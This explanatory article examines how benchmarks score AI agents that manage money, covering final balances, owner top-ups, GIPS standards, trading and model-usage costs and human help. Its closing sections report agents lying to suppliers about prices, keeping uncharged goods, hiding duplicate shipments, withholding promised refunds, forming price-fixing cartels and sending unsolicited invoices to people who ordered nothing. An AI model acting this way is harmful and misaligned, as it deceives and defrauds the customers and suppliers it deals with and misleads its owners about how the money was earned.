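# Scoring AI agents that manage money over long periods

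## What a score for a money-managing agent has to measure

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and instructions that let it act on its own. In the last two years, researchers and companies have begun giving agents real or simulated money to manage for days, months or a simulated year. An agent may order stock for a vending machine, open a web shop and buy advertising for it, or trade shares and cryptocurrency. Whoever runs the agent wants to know how well it did, and so does anyone thinking of trusting an agent with their savings.

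Scores for money-managing agents are most often based on how much money the agent has at the end. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test for AI systems from the start-up Andon Labs, ranks models by their bank balance after one simulated year. This is easy to understand, and nobody has to grade the agent's work by hand. But the balance also depends on things that have little to do with the agent, such as how much money it started with, whether the owner added more later, what the market did, and luck.

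### Where agents manage money

In a simulated business, the shop, its suppliers and its customers are all software. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the forerunner of the test above, has an agent run a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent finds wholesalers through a search engine and orders from them by email. A second program stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash on the agent's instructions. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the season, the weather and random noise. Researchers can restart such a business whenever they like, and Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

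A real business has paying customers, and its trading week can't be repeated. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three AI models thought up and opened fifteen small web businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each had $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, and ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. All fifteen lost money. The losses Andon Labs lists range from $18 for Exhibit Volume to $503 for Same Day Funeral Programs.

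Trading accounts are a mixed case, because the prices are real even when the money is not. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models report on company news and the economy, and a coordinator then decides how much to hold in each stock and in cash. In a paper account, which is a broker's account with real prices and pretend money, the system gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, gained 14.4%. Other agents trade with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts that users funded themselves, each with an agent trading ether, a cryptocurrency, for 21 days.

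### What goes into a score

A run is one complete trial of an agent. The stake is the money the agent starts with, and the horizon is the time it has. Both vary a great deal. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives each agent ¥100,000 and 365 simulated days, while *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives it a simulated start-up with $1 million and 500 days. A horizon can also be set in messages instead of days. Backlund and Petersson stopped each run after 2,000 messages, so a model that did less per day got further into the year; the longest run lasted 222 days. They also ended a run early if the agent could not pay its daily fee for ten days in a row.

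The length of a test affects what its score can show. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that Andon Labs put under an agent's control in April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. About a month later, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. The people running the experiment hoped that set-up costs explained the gap. They may be right, but a month is too short to find out.

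Account value is cash plus everything else the agent holds, priced at one moment. In the first Vending-Bench, it was the cash on hand, the cash still in the machine, and the unsold stock at its wholesale price. Including the stock changed which of the ten runs by the two best models ranked first. Only one run ended with more than $500 in cash, but another had the highest account value because its agent had kept buying more stock than it needed. Whether unsold drinks are worth their wholesale price depends on whether anyone will buy them, and the same doubt applies to the 3,000 rubber gloves that the café's agent ordered for a few staff.

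An external cash flow is money that the owner puts into the account or takes out of it. Another $1,000 from the owner counts, but sales and supplier bills do not, because they come from running the business. Vending-Bench gives the agent its starting money once, so no external cash flows follow. A real owner, however, can add money after a good month or take some out to pay the rent.

Finally, a score has to compare the agent's result with what the same money would have earned under a simple rule. For the account of Jia and colleagues, the rule was to hold SPY. For a small business, the rule can be to do nothing, which would have beaten all fifteen of the web businesses.

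Whether an agent seems to do well can depend on what it is compared with. In Chen and colleagues' simulated start-up, three models finished their best runs with more than the $1 million they started with, but a program following fixed rules beat every model tested. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports a similar result in the stock market, where some agents made more than SPY but a trend-following rule made more than any of them. The paper advises comparing every trading agent with SPY, a portfolio that holds equal amounts of each stock, and a trend-following rule.

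### Three questions behind one number

People often use an agent's final account value to judge three different things: how much money it made, how good its decisions were, and how well it will do next time.

Money made is a matter of bookkeeping:

money made = final account value − stake − money the owner added + money the owner withdrew

The amount of money an agent ends with is what matters to an owner who has bills to pay. It is the result of a single run, and a dollar gained by luck adds as much to it as a dollar earned by good judgement.

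Decision quality is how good the agent's choices were, given what it could know and the options it had. The 34.5% gain is less informative here than it looks, because Jia and colleagues state that the account ran on deterministic fallbacks, fixed rules that stand in for the language models' judgement. The gain therefore came from the rules, and they had to test the language models separately by replaying past data. In those comparisons, holding a constant share of cash gave about the same estimated return as letting the system's view of the market set the share.

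The fifteen web businesses show that profit can be a poor measure of decision quality. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business. Faisal reports that it made no sales and quotes Andon Labs' explanation that it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the twelve sales and came second, with an average loss of $203. Its funeral-programme business had the highest revenue of the fifteen, $338, and the largest loss.

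Over 77 hours, the advertising was a mistake, and spending very little was the better decision. Over a year, the same advertising might have built a customer base or continued to lose money, and the ranking cannot show which. *Business Arena* (2026) tries to evaluate decisions more directly. Alongside its simulated marketplace, it assesses which opportunities were open to the agent and which decisions captured them.

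A single run is weak evidence of how an agent will do next time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in the first Vending-Bench, $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent tried to stock products that had not arrived yet and then announced that it was closing the business.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found that even a single run lasting a year was not enough to tell most of its models apart, and it advises people who fund trading agents to treat a few good months as weak evidence. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, sets out what evidence a study needs before it can present an agent's past returns as a reason to invest in it. The review leaves open whether the agents are profitable.

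### Two equal agents and one top-up

A made-up example shows how the three questions differ. Agents A, B and C run identical shops for a year, each starting with $1,000. A and B are equally skilled, and both turn every $100 in their accounts into $120 every six months. C is less skilled and turns every $100 into $90 over the same period. Halfway through the year, B and C each receive another $1,000 from their owners.

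| Agent | Stake | Value at halfway | Owner adds | Final account value | Money made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,200 | $0 | $1,440 | $440 |
| B | $1,000 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $2,640 | $640 |
| C | $1,000 | $900 | $1,000 | $1,710 | −$290 |

B finishes $1,200 ahead of A. The owner added $1,000 of that, and the other $200 is what the added money earned in the second half. B did make more money than A, but its decisions were no better, so someone choosing an agent for next year has no reason to prefer it. C's ranking is more worrying, because C lost money in both halves of the year and still ranks above A.

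Equal final balances can mislead too. Suppose agent D, as skilled as A, starts with $500, has $600 halfway through the year, and then receives another $600 from its owner. It also ends the year with $1,440. A and D would tie on a leaderboard of final balances, although A made $440 and D made $340.

The example assumes that the agent can use new money as productively as the old money. This is roughly true for a small account trading shares in large companies, but not for a vending machine, which in Vending-Bench has twelve slots and can sell only a limited number of drinks a day. If B's extra $1,000 had sat unused in the bank, B would have ended with $2,440 and made $440, the same as A. Dividing the gain by the money available would then give B a lower score than A, even though B's decisions were no worse.

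### What fund managers agreed on

Investment managers have long faced the top-up problem. Their clients add and withdraw money whenever they like, so a fund can double in size in a year when its investments did badly. Part of the industry's answer is the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary set of rules for how investment firms calculate and present their results. CFA Institute, a non-profit association of investment professionals, runs them. The first version appeared in April 1999, and the current one took effect in January 2020.

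CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) explains that the industry needed common rules because methods of measuring and reporting performance differed considerably between countries, so clients could not readily compare firms. Firms could also show only their best results, so the standards now require them to group all the accounts they run under the same strategy and report them together. The standards generally call for a time-weighted return, which measures growth without the effect of clients' deposits and withdrawals.

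More than 1,600 organisations, including the 25 largest asset managers, claim to comply with the Global Investment Performance Standards, according to Shashoua (2026), in *Global Investment Performance Standards*. Many managers of alternative investments do not claim compliance. One compliance consultant told Shashoua that these managers see no point in complying when their clients do not ask for it.

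Only a whole firm can comply with the GIPS standards, not a single fund or portfolio (provision 1.A.1). A firm that falls short may not say that it complies "except for" some item (1.A.8), or describe its calculation method as "in accordance", "in compliance" or "consistent" with GIPS (1.A.9). An AI benchmark is not an investment firm, so it cannot claim compliance or advertise its scores as consistent with GIPS, however carefully it copies the arithmetic. CFA Institute also requires performance figures to come from actual assets under the firm's management, which would exclude a simulated shop or a paper trading account.

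An investment firm that let an agent run some of its clients' accounts could, on a literal reading of the GIPS provisions, claim compliance if it met the rules across the whole firm and reported the agent's accounts alongside the rest. This is an inference, because the standards address firms and do not discuss AI agents. For the same reason, any GIPS rule applied to a vending machine or a web shop needs to be checked for fit. A benchmark can still calculate a time-weighted return, call it that, and explain how it treated the owner's deposits.

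## The final balance as a score

Most benchmarks avoid the top-up problem by not letting anyone add or withdraw money. Every agent starts with the same stake, and the one with the most money at the end ranks first. Because the stakes are equal, the ranking is the same whether the designers publish the final balance, the profit, or the balance divided by the stake. But it can depend on what they count as money.

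### What counts towards the balance

In the first Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson counted unsold stock at its wholesale price, so buying stock never lowered an agent's score. An agent could spend $100 on drinks and keep the same score, even if no one would buy them.

The rule also affected the comparison with a human. A volunteer who ran the machine for five hours finished with $844 including stock, far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of $2,218, but the two had about the same amount of cash.

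Andon Labs scores Vending-Bench 2 by the bank balance alone, so that agents "know exactly what to optimize for". *E-Commerce Bench* adds up the money in the agent's bank account, its wallet on the sales platform, and escrow, where the platform holds customers' payments for nine days after the agent ships the goods. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, though the agent can liquidate it for 10% of what it paid. The paper reports the total as a multiple of the ¥100,000 stake.

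*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of three simulations from the phone maker OPPO, includes a shop modelled on Vending-Bench. The agent's score in this shop is its cash, plus its stock at wholesale prices, plus any goods it has paid for but not yet received.

The definition can change which of two shops scores higher. Suppose one shop ends the year with $900 in the bank, stock that cost $400, and another $100 of goods on the way, while a rival has $1,100 in the bank and no stock.

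| Scoring rule | Shop with stock | Rival without stock | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Vending-Bench | $1,300 | $1,100 | Shop with stock |
| EcoGym | $1,400 | $1,100 | Shop with stock |
| Vending-Bench 2 | $900 | $1,100 | Rival |
| E-Commerce Bench | $900 | $1,100 | Rival |

Liquidating the stock in E-Commerce Bench would add only $40. The shop with stock is probably better off than its rival if both stay open next year and the stock sells, but the rival is better off if both close for good on the last day.

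### The last weeks of the year

Andon Labs tells the agent in Vending-Bench 2, "Unrealized potential profits do not count towards your balance." In the last weeks of the year, the agent should therefore stop ordering once new goods could not arrive and sell in time, and it may need to cut prices to clear its shelves.

Suppose an agent has 15 days left and 300 cans that cost it $1 each. It can sell 10 cans a day at $2.50 or 20 a day at $1.50.

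| | Keep the price at $2.50 | Cut the price to $1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cans sold by day 365 | 150 | 300 |
| Cash from sales | $375 | $450 |
| Unsold cans at wholesale price | $150 | $0 |
| Cash plus stock | $525 | $450 |

The agent should cut the price under the rules of Vending-Bench 2, but not under those of the first Vending-Bench. An owner who plans to be open in January should not cut it either, since the other 150 cans would still sell for $2.50 each.

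Cash payments stay in the machine until the agent collects them, so any cash still there when the run ends on day 365 is left out of the score. Customers can ask for refunds at any time, but requests that would have come after the run ends don't reduce the score.

E-Commerce Bench has a similar gap. Its score includes escrow, so the agent gets credit for a sale as soon as it ships the goods, while refunds come out of escrow days later. Under the paper's definition, a parcel shipped on 30 December counts in full even if the customer would have returned it in January. This matters because between 5% and 21% of the models' goods would normally be returned, depending on what they chose to sell.

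Andon Labs told the agents how the scoring works, so an agent that clears its shelves in December is not cheating. The final balance measures two skills together, running a shop and closing one down. For the best agents, closing down probably contributes little, since a vending machine holds a few hundred dollars of stock and their balances are around $15,000. But that much stock could easily explain the $150 gap between the average balances of the models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

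Designers could reduce the effect by not telling the agent when the year ends, but then the agent would not know exactly what to aim for. They could also value stock at the price it would fetch in a quick sale. Agents would then have less reason to hoard stock than if it were valued at the wholesale price, and less reason to dump it than if it were valued at zero.

### Vending-Bench 2 and its two reference points

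Vending-Bench 2 keeps the first version's $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee, and its bankruptcy rule is much the same, but a run now lasts a simulated year. Andon Labs normally averages five runs per model. The business is also harder to run because suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business.

The daily fee adds up to $730 over the year, which is more than the $500 stake. An agent that never sold anything would run out of money on day 250, go bankrupt less than two weeks later, and score zero. An agent that ends the year with its original $500 has made $730 from its sales to cover the fee.

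Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The table shows the top ten as of 24 September 2026. It combines the leaderboard with three newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), for which the company ran each model six times.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
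|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | 14% |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | 13% |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | 13% |

The $63,000 is an estimate, so the percentages are rough. They are still useful because the balance alone doesn't show how much money there was to make. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its stake by 31, which would be an exceptional result for an investment fund, but it may have earned only a quarter of the available profit.

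According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

The leaderboard page can also show the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. For five runs, this is the fifth root of the five balances multiplied together, and one terrible run lowers it much more than it lowers the ordinary average. If an agent ended four runs with $10,000 and one with $100, its ordinary average would be $8,020 and its geometric mean about $3,980. The ordinary average suits an owner who runs many machines and can absorb a failure, but someone with a single machine might care more about the geometric mean.

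### Bankrupt runs in E-Commerce Bench

In *E-Commerce Bench*, each of 18 models ran an online business five times. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an average final balance of ¥1,431,425, about 14 times its starting money. Claude Fable 5 followed with about ¥805,000 and GPT-5.5 with ¥702,000, while Qwen3.5-Plus came last with about ¥1,100. The simulated customers and suppliers follow fixed rules, so two agents that took the same actions would end the year with the same balance.

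An agent goes bankrupt if its bank balance is negative for ten days in a row. This happened in 10 of the 90 runs, and the averages include all ten. Including them made a large difference for GPT-5.5, which went bankrupt in two of its five runs. If those two runs ended with almost nothing, the other three must have averaged about ¥1.17 million, and leaving out the failures would have lifted the model from third place to second, above Fable 5, which never went bankrupt. Including the failures is right for anyone deciding whether to give an agent money, since nobody can know in advance which runs will survive.

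An agent can go bankrupt here even if its business is profitable. It pays suppliers immediately, but customers' payments stay in escrow for nine days and then in the wallet until the agent transfers them to the bank. In one order the paper follows, the agent pays ¥2,447 on the first day and receives no cash until day 16. Both failed GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had cleared. Across all the runs, agents had a negative bank balance on 177 days, and on 66 of those days the agent could have covered the shortfall by transferring money already in the wallet.

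A model's rank can also depend heavily on which business it runs. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about $1,300. In E-Commerce Bench, Opus 4.7 bargained better than any other model and lost the least money to fraudulent suppliers, yet it finished with about ¥259,000, less than a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's total. One likely reason is that GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of 3,668 tool calls per run, against 1,023 for Opus 4.7. Agents in E-Commerce Bench can run up to four stores, which gives a busy agent much more to sell than one vending machine does.

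### Fifteen losses and a winner with no sales

Make Me a Million-Bench is a harder case for this kind of scoring, because no agent made a profit. Each of the three models ran five of the fifteen web businesses. The table uses the result Andon Labs lists for each business and revenue figures from Faisal. Average spending is the average loss plus the average revenue. The last row, the zero-action comparator, shows what the owner would have had by leaving the money in the bank.

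| Model | Loss on each business | Average loss | Sales | Average revenue | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 | $140 | $342 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 | $26 | $282 |
| Doing nothing | $0 | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

From the owner's point of view, an agent that sells nothing should be able to win. The owner asked for as much profit as possible in 77 hours, and an agent that keeps $911 of every $1,000 has served them better than one that keeps $797. If the benchmark ranked the busiest agent first, agents would have a reason to spend the owner's money just to look active.

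The final balance is hard to interpret because an agent can end up with most of its money for very different reasons. It may have looked at every opportunity and correctly decided that none would pay off in three days, or it may have been unable to run a business at all. Astra seems to have been somewhere in between. It spent $65 per business on advertising, so it was trying to get customers. But Faisal reports that it also turned paying customers away, including a Santa actor who was available in time, because it read the rule about delivering within 24 hours too literally. At least some of its missing sales were therefore a mistake.

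Adding the "doing nothing" row leaves the order of the three models unchanged, but all three now rank below an agent that never acted. This makes it clear that Astra came first among the models by losing the least, which is not evidence that it is good at business. A stricter benchmark could rank only the agents that beat this row.

The same row would be informative in other benchmarks. In E-Commerce Bench, a store has no running costs until the agent opens it, so an agent that opened none should finish with about ¥100,000. That would put it 16th out of 19, ahead of Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Plus. In Vending-Bench 2 the row would show $0, because the daily fee would use up an inactive agent's money. Such a fee is another way to stop an inactive agent from winning, but it removes a choice that real owners have, which is to keep their money and wait.

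The balance is also a poor guide to which of the fifteen businesses deserves more money. Six of the seven with the smallest losses had made no sales. Rescheck Desk, which sold energy-code reports to builders, had the eighth-smallest loss, $134, but within three days it had taken in $316, about 70% of what it spent. An investor would probably rather fund Rescheck Desk than Exhibit Volume, which lost only $18 and had no customers, although neither had shown that it could make a profit.

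### Counting more than money

A benchmark can also give points for things that will be useful later, such as skills or customers. *EcoGym* has an example of this in its second simulation, *Freelance*, in which the agent takes on paid jobs, gains skills, uses up energy and builds up stress. Besides income, *EcoGym* defines a composite score:

composite score = w₁ × money + w₂ × (a × skills + b × energy + c × (maximum stress − stress))

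The weights w₁, w₂, a, b and c set how much each part counts. Energy and stress carry over, a little like stock in a shop, so an agent that finishes exhausted has earned some of its money by making the following year harder. The composite score accounts for this, unlike the final balance.

But somebody has to choose the price of a point. Suppose freelancer X finishes with $2,000, skills of 20, energy of 10 and stress of 95 out of 100. Freelancer Y finishes with $1,500, skills of 60, energy of 80 and stress of 20. With a, b and c all set to 1, X has 35 points and Y has 220. If each point is worth $1, X wins by $2,035 to $1,720. If each point is worth $5, Y wins by $2,600 to $2,175. The ranking flips at about $2.70 a point, and nothing in the simulation makes one price more correct than another. The final balance doesn't have this problem, because its prices come from the customers, even if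 they are simulated.

*EcoGym* tells the agent to maximise a "Career Score (Wealth + Skills)" but ranks the models by income. An agent that follows the instructions and spends a day and some money on recovering its energy could therefore rank lower. Vending-Bench 2 avoids this problem because Andon Labs tells the agent exactly which number it will be scored on.

E-Commerce Bench takes a third approach. It reports final assets alongside six other measures, including bargaining, losses to fraud and how far the business fell from its peak, and doesn't combine them into one score. Readers can decide how much each measure matters. The drawback is that there is no simple leaderboard with a single winner, but it is hard to see how one number could have been fair to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

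### When the ranking is fair

Ranking agents by final balance is fair when they face the same task under the same rules, with equal starting balances, no external cash flows, and the same fixed horizon. There should also be enough runs for luck to even out, and the designers have to count every run.

Equal stakes matter because an agent with more money can buy more stock and advertise more, even if it is no better at either. The equal-stakes condition fails when an agent can raise money itself, as a start-up does, because it then partly decides the size of its own account. The condition on external cash flows fails as soon as an owner adds or withdraws money, which is how the less skilled agent C outranked A despite losing money all year.

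Evaluators can easily overlook the need to run every agent for the same number of days. The first Vending-Bench limited messages instead of days, so two agents that sold nothing could finish with different balances. One that used up its messages in 20 days would have paid $40 in fees and kept $460, while one that lasted 200 days would have paid $400 and kept $100. The second agent would have scored worse despite managing its messages better. Changing the model or rules halfway through a run causes a related problem, because one balance then covers two different tests.

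An average over few runs can depend heavily on luck. Astra's average loss of $89 is largely due to Gathered Portrait, which lost $254. The average loss for the other four businesses was $48. When agents trade in real markets, extra runs over the same dates help less, because every run goes through the same rise or fall in prices. An agent that started in a good month can beat a better one that started in a bad month.

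Even when all these conditions hold, the balance covers only the money that passed through the account. The losses in Make Me a Million-Bench, for example, do not include the cost of running the models for 77 hours.

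## Costs, human help and misconduct that a balance leaves out

An agent's owner often pays some of its costs from another account, so the final balance can look better than the owner's real result. A balance can also include money that the agent got by lying to a supplier or refusing a refund.

### Gross and net profit

Investment funds face a similar problem with fees, so the GIPS standards define two returns. The gross-of-fees return is what the investments earned after transaction costs, such as a broker's commission. The net-of-fees return also subtracts the fee the client pays the fund manager. If a fund earns 6% after transaction costs and charges a 1% fee, its gross return is 6% and its net return is about 5%.

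For an AI agent, the closest match to a manager's fee is the owner's bill for model usage. Fund fees are usually a percentage of the client's money, but that bill depends on how much text the model reads and writes. A $100 bill is 10% of a $1,000 account and 0.1% of a $100,000 account, so an agent's net percentage return may not hold for an account of a different size.

An agent's balance may omit:

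- model usage, which the owner usually pays directly to the AI company;
- trading costs, if a simulation lets the agent buy and sell for free;
- human labour, such as restocking a machine or fixing the agent's mistakes;
- harm to others, such as a refund that a customer never received.

Suppose an agent runs a vending machine for a year, starting with $1,000 and finishing with $1,400.

| | Amount |
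|---|---|
| Gross profit | $400 |
| Model usage | −$220 |
| Owner's time restocking, 8 hours at $20 | −$160 |
| Refunds the agent owed and ignored | −$50 |
| Net profit | −$30 |

The result depends on the price assigned to the owner's time. An owner who values the hours spent filling the machine at $0 would have made $130. A published net score should therefore list every deduction and its price.

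### The bill for model usage

Andon Labs lists the cost of model usage beside the scores in Vending-Bench 2 but does not subtract it from them. The table gives the scores of three models from Andon Labs' September 2026 comparison after subtracting both that cost and the $500 stake.

| Model | Average final balance | Model usage per run | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
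| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

Astra stays first, but its lead over GPT-6 Sol shrinks from $1,087 to $381, well within the ±$1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's average. The last column shows roughly what an owner would have made if the simulated sales had been real, as the bills were. Andon Labs calculates the cost from list prices and leaves out the caching discount for text that the model has already processed, so an owner might pay less.

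Astra's bill is also larger than the $500 it starts with. An agent that had to pay for its own usage might need to think less in the first weeks, when it has little cash, and could end the year with a different balance. Subtracting the bill from the final balance doesn't account for this.

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) cites an argument by Kapoor and colleagues that benchmarks should score cost as well as accuracy, because agents can otherwise make unlimited model calls for tiny gains. They propose plotting cost against accuracy and looking for the models that no other model beats on both. Andon Labs draws a line through such models on its own chart. The line helps an owner with a fixed budget, who may prefer eight machines run by GPT-6 Sol to one run by Astra.

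Model usage can cost a small real business more than everything else combined. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each had $300 in a bank account, an unlocked computer, an email address and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. The agents spent about $360 on real transactions and brought in no revenue apart from $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself. Their combined balance fell 17%, from $2,100 to $1,740.

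Model usage cost about another $2,800, or $400 per agent, which is more than each agent had to manage. This brought the full loss to about $3,160, nearly nine times the loss in the bank accounts. To break even, each agent would have needed about $450 of income in three days. Almost all of the agents chose to sleep for most of that time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row, and the bill would probably have been higher if they had worked throughout.

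### Trading costs and the order of a leaderboard

A real broker takes its charges out of the account, so the balance already reflects them. In a simulation, the agent pays only the costs that the designers include. Qu and Chen (2026) compared twelve earlier trading benchmarks in *CLQT*, a benchmark for agents that manage portfolios, and found that seven did not model transaction costs. A score from one of those seven is even more flattering than a gross-of-fees return, because GIPS subtracts transaction costs from both gross-of-fees and net-of-fees returns.

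CLQT breaks the cost of trading into several parts. Commission is the broker's charge for each order. The spread is the gap between the price at which a trader can buy and the lower price at which they can sell. Financing is the interest on borrowed money, which CLQT adds every day. Qu and Chen use four cost models for different kinds of assets, with four levels of cost. They checked the default commissions and spreads against orders filled through a live broker. In their year-long test on past data, the agents beat the defensive comparison portfolios after costs but did not clearly beat the index.

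If costs took the same amount from every agent, leaving them out would inflate the scores without changing the ranking. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) tested whether this holds by running twelve trading policies on the same artificial price paths and changing only the assumptions about how orders are filled. Five of the policies used language models and seven followed fixed rules. The near-ideal setting fills every order immediately and in full. The default setting delays orders by one step and can fill them partly or reject them. Four harsher settings add longer delays, wider spreads or tighter limits on order size.

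The price an agent pays when buying is:

price paid = closing price × (1 + half the spread + 0.02% + market impact + 0.1 × the step's price range)

Market impact is the amount by which the agent's own order moves the price. The price range is the gap between the step's highest and lowest prices, as a share of the closing price. With a spread of 0.2%, a price range of 2% and negligible market impact, the agent pays 0.32% above the closing price, plus a 0.01% commission. These costs come to $33 on a $10,000 order, or about $8,300 a year for an agent that trades this amount on all 252 trading days.

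Xue ranked the policies by Sharpe ratio, which here is the average return divided by how much returns vary. In the volatile market, the ranking changed considerably from the near-ideal to the default setting.

| Policy | Rank, near-ideal setting | Rank, default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Risk parity (a fixed rule that spreads risk evenly) | 1 | 6 |
| Buy and hold | 2 | 3 |
| Momentum (a fixed rule that buys recent winners) | 3 | 9 |
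| GLM-5 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 2 |

Most of the fixed-rule policies rebalanced at every step, and trading costs hurt frequent traders most. The language models had not become better traders, although some earned slightly more in the default setting, perhaps because it blocked some of their unprofitable trades.

Xue scores the agreement between two rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was 0.21 in the volatile market and 0.82 in the calm one, but the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap. The 0.21 comes from a test with only two assets and twelve decisions. Agreement was higher with ten assets (0.85) and when Xue ranked the policies in the volatile market by total return (0.70). So part of the difference in rankings comes from estimating volatility from just twelve returns.

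Readers cannot correct a published ranking by subtracting a standard charge from each score. Xue found almost no relationship between the trading costs a policy paid and how far it moved in the ranking. Designers have to rerun the test under different assumptions and publish how much the ranking changes.

### Paying for human help

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven real vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents could pay Andon Labs' staff a fee to place orders and restock the machines, so the balance reflected at least some of the cost of that help, but not the work of stopping an agent from ruining itself.

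One agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, held a "Happy Hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Its account then held about $1,001, which looked healthy, but the agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

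Charging the agent for the staff's time would not have shown how much it depended on them. Answering its message may have taken a few minutes, worth perhaps $10, but without an answer the business could have gone bankrupt. An owner needs to know both the cost of the help and what would have happened without it. Net profit can include the cost of the staff's hours, but the agent's dependence on help shows only in a log of each time a person stepped in, or in a test that allows no help. Make Me a Million-Bench allowed no help, according to Faisal. In the vending machine project, the agents made more than $14,000 in sales, but none made a meaningful profit despite regular intervention.

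People can also help an agent before it starts by writing better instructions. Milsom gave agents two versions of the same twelve office tasks, one with a loose brief and one that specified details such as file locations and formats. Agents given the detailed version generally worked more accurately and finished more tasks, but someone had to spend time writing those details. That time matters little if the owner reuses the instructions for a hundred runs, but it may be the largest cost of a single run.

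### Invoices for work nobody ordered

The largest sum in the Bottleneck Labs test was $12,431 in unsolicited invoices, and none of that money reached a bank account. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had set up a service that audits software projects, and it emailed free reports to the projects' owners. When its email providers limited how much it could send, it switched to invoices, because the payment company Stripe sends the invoice emails itself. Qwen sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, to people who had not ordered anything. Its reasoning described this as "a legitimate sales action." Grok 4.5 sent invoices for the remaining $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided every invoice.

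If recipients had paid a tenth of Qwen's $12,350, the agent would have ended with at least $1,235, more than four times its stake. A ranking by final balance would have placed it far ahead of the other six.

Whether this money should count as profit depends on why someone paid it. If a project owner liked the free report, paid for the full audit and received it, that was an ordinary sale, even if the approach was rude. If someone mistook the invoice for a bill they owed, the payment should be returned, so it is a debt. Ordinary accounting handles both cases by counting a payment as revenue only when the business delivers what the customer agreed to buy. The same rule would have treated the $1,000 that the vending machine's customer paid for store credit as a debt.

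A benchmark could apply this rule by counting a payment only if the customer placed an order, the agent delivered it, and the refund deadline has passed. The last condition would be hard to meet in a 72-hour test, because most refund periods are longer.

### Lies, refunds and price-fixing in the vending tests

In Vending-Bench 2, some of the agents with high balances got part of their money dishonestly. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. That supplier matched the invented price, which would save the agent $350 on every 1,000 sodas. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This definition excludes honest mistakes but probably misses some lies.

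GPT-6 Sol, which had the second-highest average balance, also lied to suppliers and kept goods they never charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, promised a customer a $3.50 refund, never sent it, and counted hundreds of dollars in avoided refunds as savings.

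Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents compete at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 started every price-fixing agreement in five early games. The model had earlier described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation." According to Neuronfeed, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 further runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time.

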